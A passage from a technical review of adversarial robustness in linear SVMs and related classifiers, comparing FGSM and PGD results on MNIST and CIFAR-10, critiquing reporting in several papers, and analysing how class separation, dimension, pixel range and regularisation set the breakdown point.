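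The explanation puts the flat part of the loss on the wrong side of the boundary. With two classes, the loss is flat only for images that are correctly classified by a sufficient margin. At a signed score of −0.5 the loss is 1.5² = 2.25, and it gets steeper as the score falls further. An image that stopped moving after crossing the boundary would already count as an error, so stalling there could not raise the measured accuracy.

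Zero gradients on correctly classified images don't explain the gap between the attacks either, because they would stop FGSM as well. Only 0.51% of MNIST images were still classified correctly after FGSM at a perturbation budget of 0.1, so at most 0.51% can have started out correctly classified with a zero gradient. That is too few to account for the 3.61-percentage-point gap at 0.05.

PGD matched or beat FGSM on logistic regression, which is also linear, and the preprint mentions no difference in the attack settings. If the settings were the same, too few steps can't explain the SVM result.

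A more promising candidate is the loss for ten classes. In the one-vs-rest scheme, the combined squared hinge loss adds a penalty for the true class's low score to a penalty for each rival's high score. An attack can increase this sum by raising several rivals a little without lifting any of them above the true class. Take three classes in which the attack can reach either of these sets of scores:

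| Scores after the attack (true class, rival A, rival B) | Combined loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00, 0.10, −0.30 | 1.00 + 1.21 + 0.49 = 2.70 | A, an error |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.90 + 1.08 + 1.08 = 3.07 | true class, correct |

PGD would select the second outcome because its loss is higher, so a better search for high loss can produce fewer errors. This is only a possible explanation because the preprint doesn't specify which loss function the attack software used.

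### Gaps and slips in the report

The preprint's experiments used an SVM wrapped in a calibration procedure that turns scores into probabilities, with three-fold cross-validation. With the default settings of scikit-learn, the software used, this procedure trains three SVMs, each on a different two-thirds of the data, passes their scores through fitted S-shaped curves and averages the probabilities. The boundaries between classes can therefore bend slightly, unlike those of a plain linear SVM. The preprint doesn't specify which gradient FGSM and PGD followed. If they followed the gradient of a plain SVM but the accuracies came from the calibrated average, the attacks and the test used different classifiers.

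It also leaves out the number of PGD steps, whether PGD began at a random point, and how many test images were attacked. It gives a scaling formula that subtracts a minimum and divides by a range, but doesn't specify whether these are computed over the whole collection or separately for each pixel. Some MNIST pixels near the border are rarely bright, so scaling each pixel separately would make the same budget correspond to a smaller change to those pixels in the original image.

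The evidence that PGD and FGSM really differ is modest. The 95% confidence intervals of the two attacks overlap at three of the four MNIST budgets and are clearly apart only at 0.01. Both attacks ran with the same three seeds, so the right test would compare them seed by seed. The preprint reports tests of this kind for differences between models, but not for the difference between the two attacks.

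The paper's discussion greatly overstates the difference between PGD and FGSM. It gives the SVM's accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.02 as 78.03%, almost 24 points above FGSM. In the results table, 78.03% is the accuracy at 0.01, and accuracy at 0.02 is 55.60%, only 1.32 points above FGSM. The paper also misreports the budget for the random forest's accuracy of 28.75% as 0.01 instead of 0.1.

An exact calculation for each of the nine rival classes would show whether the attacks missed any adversarial examples on a plain linear SVM. Until someone does this, it is safe to conclude only that the SVM's robust accuracy was no higher than the lower figure at each budget.

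### Linear models beside a convolutional network

An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019), compared a linear SVM, logistic regression and a small convolutional network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number digits cut from street photographs. The SVM used a multiclass hinge loss. The network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers.

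The deep network did better than both linear models under every attack, including FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small Euclidean perturbation by optimisation. Many people at the time assumed that deep networks were especially easy to fool. The results appeared as charts without numerical values.

Sun and colleagues measured the share of correctly classified images that remained correct under attack, which they called the Success Defense Rate. A rate of 50% corresponds to the breakdown point used here. The rate excludes images that a classifier already gets wrong, but Sun and colleagues caution that clean accuracy still affects it. The linear models were much less accurate than the network, especially on SVHN and CIFAR-10. A classifier that gets only a third of its images right may get many of those right by a narrow lead, which an attack can easily overturn.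 The comparison is therefore most informative on MNIST, where clean accuracies are closer.

*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) reports an MNIST curve for a compact convolutional network, not an SVM, trained for two passes through the 60,000 training images. The paper's two attacks used a maximum-norm budget and kept pixels between 0 and 1.

| Budget | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
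|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.63% | 97.67% | 95.03% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
| PGD | 98.63% | 97.58% | 93.90% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.05, the network classified 93.90% of images correctly under PGD, while the SVM in the July preprint classified only 10.65% correctly under FGSM. The eight-point difference in clean accuracy is much too small to explain the gap, although the network was also trained on four times as many images.

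PGD was stronger than FGSM at every budget, as expected when the gradient changes along the way, but it may not have been as strong as possible. Hummel and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, so no pixel could move more than 0.20. At a budget of 0.15, some pixels may need to move up to 0.30 from that starting point. The accuracies under PGD could therefore be too high at budgets of 0.15 and above. Repeating the attack at 0.15 with five different seeds gave accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%, but all five runs had the same limit on pixel movement, so their agreement shows only that the result is repeatable.

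### Perturbations borrowed from a neural network

An attacker without access to the SVM can also use a neural network as the surrogate. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) did this on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a deep convolutional network. They enlarged the images to 64 by 64 pixels, computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on VGG16, and passed the altered images to simpler classifiers.

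These classifiers used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) instead of raw pixels. HOG divides an image into small cells, records how strongly brightness changes in each of several directions, and then evens out the contrast within blocks of one or more cells. The "gradients" in the name are these brightness changes, not gradients of the attack's loss. The experiment tested whether HOG's coarse summary of the image filtered out the perturbations.

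The paper tried eight settings. The table shows four of them for the linear SVM, all with cells of 8 by 8 pixels.

| HOG setting | Budget | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 directions, blocks of 1 cell | 4/255 (0.016) | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| 6 directions, blocks of 3 by 3 cells | 4/255 (0.016) | 49.7% | 36.1% | 42.8% |
| 3 directions, blocks of 1 cell | 4/255 (0.016) | 30.2% | 22.8% | 25.0% |
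| 6 directions, blocks of 1 cell | 8/255 (0.031) | 41.2% | 17.7% | 27.2% |

Larger blocks improved accuracy both on clean data and under attack, but the perturbations still reduced accuracy substantially. Clean accuracy differs between the first and last rows even though the features were the same, which gives a rough idea of the variation between training runs. Hsain and colleagues ran each setting only once and gave no confidence intervals.

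FGSM did more damage than PGD in all eight settings, and the same was true for the other classifiers. PGD did more damage on VGG16 itself, where accuracy fell from 98% to about 18% under FGSM and about 1% under PGD. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD adapts its perturbation too closely to VGG16, so less of its effect carries over to other classifiers. The SVM's hinge loss cannot be responsible, because the attack did not use the SVM's gradient. A PGD result weaker than FGSM can therefore have different causes, and on a transferred attack it is not evidence of gradient stalling.

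The paper reports no test with random pixel changes of the same size. Such a test would show how much of the damage was specific to perturbations designed to fool VGG16 and how much any noise that disturbs edges would cause.

Hsain and colleagues attacked the full training set and trained the final classifiers on all of the clean data, so the accuracies appear to describe images that the classifiers had already seen. This probably matters little for the linear SVM, since its cross-validated accuracy was 41.3%, close to the 42.0% in the table. The gap was much larger for the SVM with a curved boundary, which had a cross-validated accuracy of 33.4% but 74.3% in the table.

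The paper also reports an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered images, each treated as a list of pixel values, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. For an image with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 cannot lower the similarity below about 0.998. Either the perturbations exceeded the stated budget or the similarity was computed on something other than pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

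Even at face value, the results don't show that an SVM is more robust with HOG features than with raw pixels. The SVM in the July preprint lost all its accuracy at 0.005, but that attack used the SVM's own gradients. A perturbation computed through HOG and the SVM together might do far more damage than one computed on VGG16.

### The results side by side

The next table compares the budgets at which accuracy falls to half its clean level. All budgets are on the 0 to 1 scale and in the maximum norm, though the July preprint does not name its norm. Where a source ran both attacks, the row uses the one that lowered accuracy more near that budget. The logistic regression result for threes and sevens comes from Goodfellow and colleagues.

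| Source | Task | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack | Accuracy halves at a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* | MNIST, ten classes | linear SVM | 90.5% | FGSM | between 0.02 and 0.05 |
| *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* | MNIST, ten classes | logistic regression | 91.3% | PGD | between 0.02 and 0.05 |
| Hummel and colleagues | MNIST, ten classes | convolutional network | 98.6% | PGD | between 0.10 and 0.15 |
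| Goodfellow and colleagues | MNIST, threes and sevens | logistic regression | 98.4% | FGSM | below 0.25 |
| *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* | CIFAR-10, ten classes | linear SVM | 32.5% | FGSM | below 0.001 |
| *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* | CIFAR-10, ten classes | logistic regression | 35.6% | PGD | between 0.001 and 0.002 |
| Hsain and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ten classes | linear SVM on HOG | 41–42% | FGSM from VGG16 | between 0.016 and 0.031 |

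An attack may miss errors, so the true breakdown point can be lower than these ranges but not higher. The gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 is large for both linear models on raw pixels.

### Why two-class and ten-class results don't form one ranking

An attacker can evade a ten-class SVM by making any one of the nine wrong classes outscore the correct one. If a given perturbation budget were enough to do this for each wrong class on 10% of images, and these events were independent, the attacker would succeed on 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% of images. The events are not independent in practice, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows how accuracy under attack can be much lower in a ten-class test than in a two-class test, even when no single pair of classes is easy to confuse.

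Sun and colleagues saw a similar tendency in neural networks. When they trained networks on growing sets of classes from the same image collection, robustness generally fell.

Two-class results also depend on which classes are used. Jin and colleagues' 45 SVMs, one for each pair of digits, had clean accuracies from 91% to 99%. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) used zeros against ones and threes against eights on MNIST, and cats against dogs and dogs against airplanes on CIFAR-10. Results from different pairs may differ because of the images rather than the training method. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends especially strongly on the task. In the two-class CIFAR-10 test in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, every classifier except the linear SVM reached about 85%, far above any ten-class accuracy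 reported here for models trained on raw pixels.

The quality of the attack also differs, because a single attack on ten classes may push the image toward the wrong rival. In an early example, from *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), the attack on a one-vs-rest SVM moves the image along the weight vector of the true class alone. (The paper describes the direction as orthogonal to that vector, but an orthogonal move would leave the score unchanged.) Moving along the weight vector is the best Euclidean perturbation for two classes, but with ten it lowers the true class's score without accounting for changes in the rivals' scores, so a different direction may change the prediction at a smaller budget.

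Methods that prove robustness run into a related difficulty. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) computes a range for each class that must contain its score under every allowed perturbation. In one example, the range is 3.4 to 4.2 for the winning class and 1.5 to 3.5 for its closest rival. The ranges overlap, so the method can't prove that the prediction is safe, even though no allowed perturbation changes it. The winner's lowest score and the rival's highest need not occur under the same perturbation. For a linear SVM, this problem can be avoided by computing the range of the difference between the two scores, as in the exact calculation for each rival.

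The method of combining two-class SVMs also matters. The verification paper uses one-vs-one voting, in which 45 SVMs each choose between two of the ten classes and the class with the most votes wins. An attacker must change enough votes to change the winner, which is different from raising one other class's score above the true class's. Results reported for a "ten-class linear SVM" on the same images can therefore come from classifiers with different boundaries.

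## Why the breakdown point differs between datasets

For a two-class linear SVM without a box constraint, the breakdown point under a maximum-norm budget is

(median signed score of the correctly classified examples) / ‖w‖₁.

Anything that makes one dataset break down earlier than another must lower the typical score or raise the 1-norm. It helps to split the ratio further:

maximum-norm distance = (Euclidean distance to the boundary) / (‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂).

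The divisor measures how widely the SVM spreads its weights and is at most √d, which is 28 on MNIST and 55.4 on CIFAR-10. In the five-point example, the median point lies at a Euclidean distance of 1.96, so the breakdown point is 1.96/28 = 0.070.

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* estimates that the ten-class SVM's breakdown point is about forty times higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

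### Distance between the classes

For equally common classes, the average signed Euclidean distance to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class averages μ₊ and μ₋, as explained earlier. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* proves a related bound that includes the error rate. For a classifier with no offset,

average distance to the boundary ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ + 2MR,

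where distances are Euclidean, M is the largest length an input can have and R is the error rate. With an offset, the last term becomes 4MR. The error rate appears because the average counts the distance of a misclassified example as positive. The bound holds for every choice of weights, so if the two average images are close together, no training method can produce a linear classifier that is both accurate and robust.

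The paper illustrates this with square images that contain one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. Averaged over all positions of the line, the two classes differ only in this brightness shift. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right, but it ignores the orientation that a person would notice. If a = 0.1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, the Euclidean distance from the classifier's decision boundary to every image is 0.1 at any resolution. The maximum-norm distance is a, which is 0.0036 for 784 pixels and 0.002 for 2,500.

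The experiments used one pair of classes from each collection, with all images scaled to a Euclidean length of 1 and the regularisation chosen by cross-validation.

| Linear SVM | MNIST, fours and fives | CIFAR-10, airplanes and automobiles |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Test accuracy | 93.0% | 78.7% |
| Average distance to the boundary | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Average radius for random noise | 0.97 | 0.94 |
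| Class-mean term in the bound | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Average distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The distance to the boundary halves from MNIST to CIFAR-10, and the class-mean term falls by slightly more than half. This agrees with the explanation, but the full bound doesn't predict the drop in distance. With training error rates of 4.8% on MNIST and 14.5% on CIFAR-10, the version without an offset allows an average distance of 0.24 on MNIST and 0.35 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value is higher because the larger error term outweighs the smaller distance between the class means.

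The noise radius is the length at which 1% of random perturbations change the prediction, and it barely differs between the tasks. For a linear classifier in many dimensions, it is approximately the distance to the boundary times √d/2.33. This gives 0.96 on MNIST and 0.95 on CIFAR-10, almost exactly the measured values. The distance to the boundary is half as large on CIFAR-10, but √d is about twice as large, so the two SVMs would appear equally robust in a test with random noise.

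SVMs with curved boundaries showed an even larger gap. The best of them reached an average distance of 0.32 on MNIST but only 0.06 on CIFAR-10. The search may have missed smaller perturbations for these classifiers, so both figures are upper limits.

Scaling every image to length 1 makes these distances hard to compare with pixel budgets. Suppose the root-mean-square pixel value is about 0.33 for a digit and 0.5 for a photograph. The images then have lengths of 9.2 and 27.7 before scaling, and the average distances become roughly 0.74 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Dividing by √d gives the smallest maximum-norm distances consistent with these figures, about 0.026 and 0.020. This rough conversion suggests that a linear SVM on CIFAR-10 need not break down at a thousandth of the pixel range. The ten-class task and the training settings probably contribute a good deal to the fortyfold gap.

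Hölder's inequality gives a version of the class-mean ceiling for maximum-norm budgets. If the classes are equally common, the average signed distance is at most half the largest difference between μ₊ and μ₋ at any single pixel. For example, if the average images differ by at most 0.1 at any pixel, no linear classifier can have an average signed distance above 0.05. The ceiling applies to the average, so the median, and therefore the breakdown point, can be somewhat higher.

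### Number of pixels

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and an MNIST image has 784, or 3.92 times fewer. How much this raises ‖w‖₁ depends on what else stays the same:

- If ‖w‖₂ and the relative spread of the weights stay the same, ‖w‖₁ grows by √3.92 = 1.98.
- If the average absolute weight stays the same, ‖w‖₁ grows by 3.92.

In the five-point example, ‖w‖₁ would rise from 15.68 to 31.0 or 61.4. If the scores stayed the same, the breakdown point would fall from 0.070 to 0.035 or 0.018, respectively.

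Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, give an example in which the scores do stay the same. Each pixel is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. One labelling rule assigns the class by whether a particular pixel exceeds 0.5, and the other by whether the sum of all d pixels exceeds d/2. A linear classifier can label every image correctly under either rule, but they prove that its error under attack is 2ε with the first rule and at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) with the second.

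The first classifier therefore has a breakdown point of 0.25 at any resolution. For the second, a normal approximation to the sum gives a breakdown point of 0.0070 with 784 pixels and 0.0035 with 3,072. It falls because ‖w‖₁ equals √d and so grows with the number of pixels, while the typical size of the score stays the same when ‖w‖₂ is fixed at 1.

Real images don't behave like this when their resolution increases, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. As an extreme case, suppose we replace every MNIST pixel with a two-by-two block of copies. Dividing each original SVM weight equally among the four copies leaves the score, ‖w‖₁ and the breakdown point unchanged, even though d has quadrupled. Copying a grey image into three colour channels works the same way.

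Enlarging images without adjusting C changes the regularisation as well as the resolution. Splitting each weight into four equal parts divides ‖w‖₂² by four, so the same C acts like a C four times as large on the original images.

The factors 1.98 and 3.92 therefore describe hypothetical scenarios and are not estimates of the effect on real data. The effective number of MNIST pixels is also smaller than 784, because w is a weighted sum of training images and a pixel that is black in all of them has a weight of exactly zero.

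### Signal and noise

Resolution matters less than how much evidence each pixel adds and how much random variation comes with it. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, model each class as its average image plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Let m be half the Euclidean distance between the class averages and θ the angle between w and μ₊ − μ₋. If the classes are equally common and the boundary passes midway between their averages, the accuracy under a maximum-norm attack is

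Φ((m cos θ − ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The term m cos θ is the average Euclidean distance from the boundary. The attack subtracts the budget times the spread of the weights, and σ determines how steeply accuracy falls. (A simplified formula for Euclidean budgets in the same paper also multiplies ε by cos θ, which does not follow from the general one.)

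The next table compares two datasets with σ = 0.25. In both, w points from one class average to the other and all its weights have the same magnitude. The first has 784 pixels and m = 0.5; the second has 3,072 pixels and m = 0.25.

| Budget | Strong signal, 784 pixels | Weak signal, 3,072 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.002 | 96.2% | 71.1% |
| 0.005 | 92.5% | 45.7% |
| 0.01 | 81.1% | 11.2% |
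| 0.02 | 40.5% | 0.03% |
| Breakdown point | 0.018 | 0.0054 |

The breakdown points differ by a factor of 3.35. Raising only the number of pixels would lower the first breakdown point to 0.0092, a factor of 1.98. Halving only the signal would lower it to 0.011, a factor of 1.69. Multiplying these two factors gives the full factor of 3.35.

How the signal is distributed can matter more than either. If all of the stronger signal were in one pixel and the SVM used only that pixel, clean accuracy would still be 97.7%, but the breakdown point would be 28 times as high, at 0.51. Shi and Ding also derive the minimum signal strength needed for a robust linear classifier to exist. Under the maximum norm, this minimum grows very slowly with dimension, as √(log d). That result assumes the most favourable case, in which the weights concentrate on one feature, but image classes rarely differ in only one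 pixel.

Shi and Ding checked their Euclidean formulas on artificial data with 361 features. For each setting, they trained linear SVMs on 4,000 points, tested them on 1,000 and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The error rates agreed closely with the formulas. The SVMs were fairly accurate on clean data once m/σ exceeded 2 but needed a much higher m/σ to withstand attack. With m/σ = 3, the best possible classifier is about 99.9% accurate on clean inputs, but a Euclidean budget of 5.7σ reduces its accuracy to 0.3%.

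That budget is almost enough to move the average of one class onto the average of the other, a distance of 6σ. Shi and Ding argue that such a change alters the true class and should not count against the classifier. They therefore propose a separate, smaller limit δ on movement along the line between the averages. With this limit, the best classifier can be robust at a signal strength that is enough for good clean accuracy. But a trained SVM whose weights are at a small angle θ to that line still loses about ε sin θ of margin, and ε can be large.

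A low breakdown point may result from a small m, which is a property of the dataset, or from a small cos θ, the boundary tilting discussed earlier, which depends on training. The angle θ is therefore worth measuring before attributing a low breakdown point to the data. The normal model is only a rough guide to either cause on real images, because their pixels are correlated and limited to the range 0 to 1.

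### Room to move within the pixel range

A histogram in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that MNIST pixel values cluster near 0 and 1, so clipping removes part of the strongest unconstrained perturbation.

Suppose 80% of the pixels in an image are black and the attack would darken half of them. Black pixels can't get darker, so in the five-point SVM, where all weights have the same size, the attack loses 40% of its effect. If the other pixels can change by the full budget, the score falls by at most 9.41 per unit of budget instead of 15.68, and the point with a signed score of 1.1 reaches the decision boundary at a budget of 0.117 instead of 0.070.

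Clipping probably blocks a smaller share of the attack on typical digits. Where a class usually has ink, bright pixels tend to support the correct answer, so the attacker darkens them. Where it usually has background, bright pixels tend to count against the correct answer, so the attacker brightens pixels that are already black. The pixel range allows both changes, so clipping mainly protects pixels that depart from this pattern. Even if clipping removed half of the attack, it would only double the breakdown point.

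On CIFAR-10, clipping hardly matters at the budgets where linear SVMs fail. A budget of 0.002 is about half a grey level, so only pixels already at 0 or 255 can be clipped.

Ding and colleagues tested how the pixel range affects neural networks trained with PGD attacks. They made CIFAR-10 images more binary by pushing every pixel value away from 0.5 and retrained a network on each version. At their saturation level 16, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.09, yet people can still recognise the objects. Accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255 rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Blurring the edges of MNIST digits, which makes the pixels less binary, reduced robustness.

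More binary images leave the attacker less room within the range 0 to 1. This did not explain the improvement, because the differences between the datasets remained when Ding and colleagues allowed pixel values outside that range. Saturation also increases contrast. In the example above, it increases a difference of 0.2 between two pixels to 0.82, while the budget stays the same. This suggests that contrast can make a dataset more robust even when clipping contributes little.

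Greater distance between classes did not fully explain robustness either. Ding and colleagues adjusted the contrast of several MNIST versions so that they had the same average distance between classes. At a distance of 7.12, robustness was 91.3% for blurred digits, 94.6% for the original digits and 98.6% for digits with purely black and white pixels. These networks were trained on attacked images, so clipping may affect them differently from an SVM trained on clean images. For a linear SVM, D(ε) gives the effect of clipping exactly.

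Large budgets can also be misleading when images are nearly binary. A classifier that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 can withstand changes of almost 0.5, but *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* shows that perturbations within that range can make a human read a different digit. The original and perturbed images are identical after rounding, so the classifier keeps the old label. Low-contrast images have this problem at much smaller budgets. In a toy example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, pictures of a basketball and a soccer ball differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel, so an attacker with that budget can replace one with the other.

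### Clean accuracy, feature scaling and C

Low clean accuracy can lower the breakdown point, even though the breakdown point is measured relative to clean accuracy, because a less accurate classifier tends to have smaller margins on the examples it classifies correctly.

A rough estimate of the effect assumes that the signed distances to the nearest rival are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation on both datasets but different averages. Under this assumption, the ten-class SVM's clean accuracies of 90.54% on MNIST and 32.46% on CIFAR-10 imply breakdown points of 1.43 and 0.53 standard deviations, respectively. Low clean accuracy would then account for a factor of 2.7 between the breakdown points. This factor overlaps with class separation and signal strength, which also affect clean accuracy, so multiplying the factors from every section would count the same cause more than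 once.

Lower clean accuracy doesn't always mean lower robustness. Ding and colleagues compared Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with a version that contains only the edges of the clothes. Ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of 88.3% on the edge images and 92.7% on the full pictures. After training on PGD attacks, though, accuracy under attack was 86.6% on the edge images and 65.3% on the full pictures.

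Feature scaling changes how heavily the SVM penalises the weight on each pixel during training. If we divide each pixel by its own standard deviation before training, a pixel that rarely changes can get a small weight on the standardised scale that becomes much larger on the original scale. For example, a standardised weight of 0.02 on a border pixel with a standard deviation of 0.01 is a weight of 2 on the 0 to 1 scale. In the five-point SVM, this one pixel would add 2 to a total ‖w‖₁ of 15.68. Converting the attack budget back to pixel units doesn't undo the effect of scaling on the learned weights.

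The same C also regularises by different amounts at different pixel scales. If the software doesn't penalise the offset, multiplying all pixels by a constant c has the same effect as multiplying C by c² on the original scale. Training on values from 0 to 255 with C = 1 is therefore equivalent to training on values from 0 to 1 with C = 65,025. The balance between the penalty on weights and the hinge loss also depends on image contrast, the number of pixels and the number of training images, so using C = 5 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 doesn't regularise the two models equally.

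Weak regularisation lets an SVM use large weights to fit individual training images, which can raise ‖w‖₁ more than it raises the typical test score. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tested linear SVMs and other classifiers with several regularisation settings, on MNIST among other datasets, and linked a model's inherent vulnerability to its complexity. The logistic regression models in *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* also suggest that training matters. Their estimated breakdown points differed between the datasets by a factor of about 24, compared with about 40 for the SVMs. Both types of model used the same images, so neither dimension nor pixel range can explain this difference, but it is tentative because the attacks may have missed some errors.

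### Attributing an observed gap

To find out why one SVM breaks down earlier than another, change one factor at a time and recompute the exact thresholds after each change. A gradient attack could confuse the results by stalling on one version and not on another. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the comparison could proceed as follows:

1. Train two-class SVMs on equal numbers of images with pixels from 0 to 1. Use several pairs of classes from each dataset, choose C by validation and record the clean accuracy and breakdown point of each SVM.
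2. For each SVM, compute the median Euclidean distance of the correctly classified test examples and divide it by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This gives the breakdown point without the box and shows whether the difference comes from the distances or from the spread of the weights.
3. Keep the weights fixed and compute the breakdown point again with the box. The ratio of the two results is the effect of clipping.
4. Convert CIFAR-10 to grey, shrink it to 28 by 28 pixels and retrain. Then do the same for colour and resolution separately. As a control, enlarge MNIST by copying pixels and adjust C for the number of copies, which should leave the breakdown point unchanged.
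5. Rescale the contrast of one dataset to match the distance between class averages in the other, and retrain with C adjusted for the new scale. Measure the angle between w and the difference of the averages each time.
6. Compare pairs of classes with similar clean accuracy across the two datasets. Vary C over a wide range for each pair to see how much of the remaining gap depends on regularisation.
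7. Repeat the main comparison with ten classes, using the smallest threshold over the nine rivals.

Ratios are more useful than differences because the effects of dimension and signal strength multiply in the normal model. On real images these effects can interact, so the changes are worth making in more than one order. If shrinking the images explains a factor of 2 before the contrast is matched but only 1.3 afterwards, the experiment doesn't support a single figure for the effect of dimension.

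None of the studies discussed here carried out this full comparison for linear SVMs. The evidence for the separate causes varies:

| Cause | What researchers tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Class separation | *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* measured linear SVMs on one pair of classes from each dataset | that separation caused the difference, since accuracy, dimension and training-set size also changed |
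| Dimension | Ding and colleagues proved its effect for independent pixels | its effect on real images, where pixels are correlated |
| Signal and noise | Shi and Ding confirmed the Euclidean formulas with linear SVMs on artificial data | how well the model describes MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Pixel range and contrast | Ding and colleagues changed both datasets and retrained neural networks | the size of either effect for linear SVMs |
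| Clean accuracy, scaling and C | the July 2026 measurements compared two linear models at a single value of C | how much each contributes to the gap between the datasets |

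## Training choices that move the breakdown point

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves every distance to the boundary unchanged, so small weights alone do not protect a linear SVM. A training choice alters robust accuracy only if it changes the direction of w or the ratio of b to the length of w.

Changing b shifts the boundary without turning it. Suppose the two classes are equally common, every positive example lies 0.10 from the boundary, and every negative example lies 0.04 from it. Accuracy then falls to 50% at a budget of 0.04. Moving the boundary 0.03 toward the positive class puts every example 0.07 away, which raises the breakdown point to 0.07 and keeps clean accuracy at 100%. The gain is limited because a shift reduces the distance for one class by as much as it increases the distance for the other. To raise the average distance over both classes, training has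 to change the direction of w.

### Boundary tilting

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) measure how far w has turned using the deviation angle δ, the angle between w and the line joining the two class averages. This angle is zero for a classifier that assigns each image to the nearer class average. The average Euclidean distance to the boundary is then at its maximum, half the distance between the class averages. At other angles it is cos δ times that maximum, so a deviation of 60 degrees halves it.

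Tanay and Griffin reflect each image through the boundary to tell a real change of class from an adversarial one. If reflecting the threes produces sevens, the attack has changed the digit, and they don't count it as adversarial. If a reflected three still looks like the same three, the boundary lies too close to the data. When the boundary passes midway between the class averages, their measure of this effect equals δ.

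A steeply tilted boundary can still classify well, because data vary little in some directions. Suppose one feature is 0.2 or −0.2 depending on the class and a second feature is always zero. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) give every example the same score, but ‖w‖₁ rises from 1 to 6 and the maximum-norm distance falls from 0.2 to 0.033, because an attacker can change the second feature even though it never varies in the data. In Tanay and Griffin's example with normally distributed data, the variance along one direction is a millionth of that along the other. Tilting the boundary toward the low-variance direction from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the classifications.

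Weak regularisation can let training tilt the boundary to fit an unusual image. Suppose such an image has a signed score 1 short of the target, and it stands out by 0.01 in a pixel that otherwise hardly varies. A weight of 100 on that pixel makes up the shortfall. This adds 5,000 to the penalty ½‖w‖₂² and reduces the hinge-loss term by C, so it lowers the training objective only if C exceeds 5,000. If the image stands out by 0.01 in 100 such pixels, a weight of 1 on each also makes up the shortfall but adds only 50 to the penalty. Both solutions add 100 to ‖w‖₁, the only property of the weights that determines how far a maximum-norm attacker can shift the score. In the five-point SVM, where ‖w‖₁ was 15.68, either solution would divide every threshold by 7.4.

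Tanay and Griffin trained soft-margin and hard-margin linear SVMs on artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an expected error below 2.5%. The soft-margin SVM's weight vector, w, stayed close to the direction of the line joining the class averages. The hard-margin SVM fitted every noise image, which left its w almost at right angles to that line.

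They then trained linear SVMs on MNIST threes and sevens with seven values of C, from 0.00001 to 10. The angle grew almost in proportion to the logarithm of C. The last column of the table follows from the cosine formula.

| Linear SVM | Deviation angle (share of a right angle) | Average distance (share of its ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial images, soft margin | 0.032 | 99.9% |
| Artificial images, hard margin | 0.97 | 4.7% |
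| Threes and sevens, C = 0.00001 | 0.048 | 99.7% |
| Threes and sevens, C = 10 | 0.92 | 12.5% |
| Threes and sevens, standardised pixels | 0.95 | 7.8% |
| Threes and sevens, whitened | 1.00 | about 0 |

Across the range of C, the average distance changes by a factor of eight. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01 and rose for larger values, while training error approached zero. Lowering C from 10 to 0.01 therefore raised clean accuracy and reduced the angle. Lowering it further continued to reduce the angle but also reduced clean accuracy. The best C depends on the pixel scale and the number of training images, so 0.01 doesn't transfer to other projects. The experiment also doesn't give a breakdown point, because Tanay and Griffin measured angles, not accuracy at a series of budgets.

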